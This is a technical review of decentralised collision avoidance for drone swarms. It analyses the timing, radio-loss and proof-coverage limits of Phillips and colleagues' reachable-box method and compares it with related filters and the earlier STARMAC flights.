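Outdoors, the drones tracked a target on the ground over an area of 7,800 m². The ground station then ordered them all to the same position and height, as a faulty swarm controller might. As they accelerated towards each other, their boxes grew and overlapped, and the drones braked.

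The campaign comprised 140 vehicle flights, 48 of them from six flights with all eight drones. Phillips and colleagues don't say how many drones took part in the other flights. They report that the program detected all 140 deliberate attempts to cause a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and that the drones avoided every collision. They use the number 140 for both flights and attempts. The result is good, but a method that fails once in 50 attempts would have about a 6% chance of passing all 140.

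### Where the time goes

A full check took 500 to 520 ms on average, and the radio accounted for 300 to 500 ms of that. Phillips and colleagues measured each step in two phases of flights, using a revised program in the second. The table gives the range of the longest times on the eight drones.

| Step | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| computing the box | 15–16 ms | 4.7–5.3 ms |
| sending it by radio | 0.58–0.97 s | 1.9–2.8 s |
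| decoding a received box | 0.12–0.13 ms | 0.03–0.07 ms |
| comparing it with the drone's own | 0.007–0.012 ms | 0.58–0.71 ms |

In the first phase, computing the box took up to three times the 5 ms limit. The program started another pass whenever any time was left, even if the pass could not finish within the limit. The fitted curve gives a total time of about 417 × 1.92ⁿ microseconds for *n* passes, so each new pass nearly doubles the total. A pass started just before the limit would therefore finish at about 9.6 ms. The rest of the overrun probably had another cause, such as other programs using the processor.

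In the second phase, the program used the curve to predict the total time after the next pass, added 5%, and started the pass only if the result was within the limit. In the example above, it would stop after the third pass because it predicts 6.0 ms for the fourth. On six of the eight drones, the longest time still exceeded 5 ms by up to 0.3 ms. Phillips and colleagues call these measured maxima worst-case execution times, but they aren't true bounds like the one Lübke and Schupp derived for a similar algorithm. The difference hardly matters for these drones, because even 16 ms is only 3% of the half second between checks.

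The radio delays were longer in the second phase than in the first, and Phillips and colleagues don't explain why. In the first phase, two drones had much longer maximum delays than the other six, despite identical hardware and software.

Phillips and colleagues also calculated how many drones the program could handle. Every half second, a drone computes one box, then decodes and compares one box from every other drone. Using the longest times from the first phase, they get a limit of 3,968 drones. The comparison took far longer in the second phase, and those times give a limit of only about 630. Neither figure accounts for the radio, which they expect to fail long before the processor does. They suggest giving each drone its own time slot so that messages don't collide.

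Tran and colleagues had included the radio in their estimate and arrived at 64 to 168 drones, but they had simulated the drones over a network that delivered a message in 1 to 2.6 ms, over a hundred times faster than the average outdoors. With the outdoor delays, their formula would allow at most two drones. The formula is too pessimistic for that case because it assumes that a drone receives messages one after another, while their delays can overlap.

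### When messages don't arrive

On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. If a box doesn't arrive, the program detects no overlap and the drone flies on.

Phillips and colleagues did not make the radio more reliable. They instead chose the look-ahead and the interval between checks so that several messages can get through before a collision. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The first message leaves the 4-second look-ahead minus the radio delay until the collision, and four more have to follow in that time. The interval between checks can therefore be at most

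(look-ahead − radio delay) / 4

The paper's formula has a plus sign where it should have a minus, which would mean that a slower radio allows less frequent checks. With a 0.5-second delay, the correct formula allows up to 0.875 seconds between checks, so the paper's 0.5-second interval is short enough.

But under the formula, the fifth message can arrive at the moment of collision, which leaves no time to brake. A drone flying at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so it needs the message at least one second before the collision. The table shows how many messages meet this condition with a check every half second.

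| Radio delay | Messages that arrive in time to brake | Chance of receiving at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 | 99.6% |
| 1.0 s | 5 | 99.0% |
| 2.0 s | 3 | 93.6% |
| 2.8 s | 1 | 60% |

The delays in the first phase fit within the first two rows of the table. In the second phase, seven of the eight drones had maximum delays above 2 seconds, although it is unlikely that every message in an encounter would take that long. The table also assumes that message losses are independent, but if something blocks the radio for several seconds, the drone loses all the messages sent during that time.

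A safer program would brake when it has no valid box from one of the other drones. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a drone would have up to seven unexpired boxes from each neighbour, and the chance of losing all seven is 0.16%. With seven neighbours, it would brake unnecessarily about 1% of the time. In Hilscher and colleagues' lane-change protocol, a lost message likewise stops the manoeuvre rather than causing a collision.

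### Braking inside the last box

Tran and colleagues prove that if two valid boxes don't overlap, the drones cannot collide until the first of the boxes expires. The proof assumes that the boxes contain every possible trajectory, and it subtracts a margin for differences between the drones' clocks. Phillips and colleagues leave out this margin because GPS synchronises the clocks. Tran and colleagues require a minimum distance between boxes, while Phillips and colleagues test only whether the boxes overlap, so their 1.5 m allowance for GPS errors also has to cover the width of the drones.

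The proof doesn't cover braking. Phillips and colleagues chose the 4-second look-ahead because it gave the drones enough time to stop in simulations. A short argument would cover much of what the proof leaves out. Each box contains the drone's current position and its path for the next 4 seconds, so a drone that brakes in a straight line stays inside the box it has already sent. If two boxes overlap for the first time at one check and both drones brake, each stops inside its box from the previous check, when no boxes overlapped. At 10 m/s, a drone covers 5 m until the next check, 5 m while the message is on its way and 10 m while braking. These 20 m fit into a box 40 m long.

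This argument works for any number of drones because each drone only has to stop in a space that no other drone has claimed. Barrier functions for pairs of drones, by contrast, can require a drone to move in two directions at once.

It fails if a drone changes course. The program computes the box from the drone's current velocity and measured acceleration, and a new command can change both at once. The order to fly to the same point was such a command. Suppose a hovering drone accelerates at 5 m/s², then brakes equally hard when a message arrives. If the message arrives after one second, the drone stops 5 m from where it started, within the 6 m that the allowance for speed errors adds to the box over 4 seconds. If the message arrives after two seconds, the drone stops 20 m away, far outside the box.

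Boxes that allowed for every possible command would remove this gap but take up much more space. A hovering drone that can accelerate at 5 m/s² up to 10 m/s can travel 30 m in 4 seconds. Drones at the same height would therefore have to hover 60 m apart, so only four would fit in a square of 7,800 m².

### A filter that checks the backup manoeuvre

Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, include the backup manoeuvre in the proof. Their safety filter computes where two drones could end up if a backup controller took over now, and changes the planner's command only as much as needed to keep that escape available. The backup controller acts like springs that pull or push the drones until they are 1 m apart sideways and 1 m apart in height. Once both are close enough to this arrangement and slow enough, the backup controller keeps them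 safe permanently, so the filter only has to ensure that they can reach this small safe region within one second.

Their reachable sets are also boxes. The program computes two opposite corners of the box with one simulation of a system that has twice as many variables. It checks only nine moments within the second, most of them close to the moment that gave the best result in the previous cycle. A cycle typically took 2.5 to 3 ms on the drone's own computer, and the filter ran 100 times a second. In an indoor flight, a deliberately unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart.

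The method doesn't scale easily because the program has to evaluate the safe region's boundary at every corner of the box. Two drones that move only in a vertical plane have eight state variables, so the box has 2⁸ = 256 corners. Three drones would have 13 variables and 8,192 corners.

Llanes and colleagues limit disturbances in the model to 0.0000005 m/s² of sideways acceleration and 0.0001 m/s² of vertical acceleration. Even a light breeze exceeds these limits, so the proof would not cover an outdoor flight. Wider limits would make the boxes larger, so fewer states would pass the check.

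### Earlier flights with STARMAC

Stanford's STARMAC quadrotors flew years earlier with a collision-avoidance method that had a proof. Hoffmann and Tomlin's *Decentralized Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Acceleration Constrained Vehicles* describes drones that broadcast their positions and velocities ten times a second. For each neighbour, a drone uses a formula to calculate a danger region around itself, which is longer the faster the two approach each other. When a neighbour reaches the edge of its region, the drone accelerates away from it as hard as it can. If several neighbours reach the edges of their regions at once, the drone accelerates away from the centre of the group.

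The proof covers two or three drones that move in a plane. For larger groups, Hoffmann and Tomlin rely on simulations with up to 200 drones, in which each drone's computation took 9.2 ms per step on a laptop-class processor. In flight, pilots deliberately tried to make the drones collide. The drones were supposed to stay 2 m apart, but according to the GPS data they came 0.1 m closer than that at a closing speed of 5 m/s. At that speed, they get up to 0.5 m closer between two updates, and Hoffmann and Tomlin had not added a margin for this. Hoffmann and Tomlin left the effect of communication delays to future work.

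Phillips and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which Gillula and colleagues applied reachability analysis to four STARMAC drones. Phillips and colleagues see an advantage over that study in broadcasting finished boxes, because each drone then computes only its own. But their drones had time to compute the boxes of seven neighbours as well, which would take about 35 ms of every 500 ms. The drones could then send shorter messages containing only their measured motion. Shorter messages might get through more often on these radios, but this is untested.
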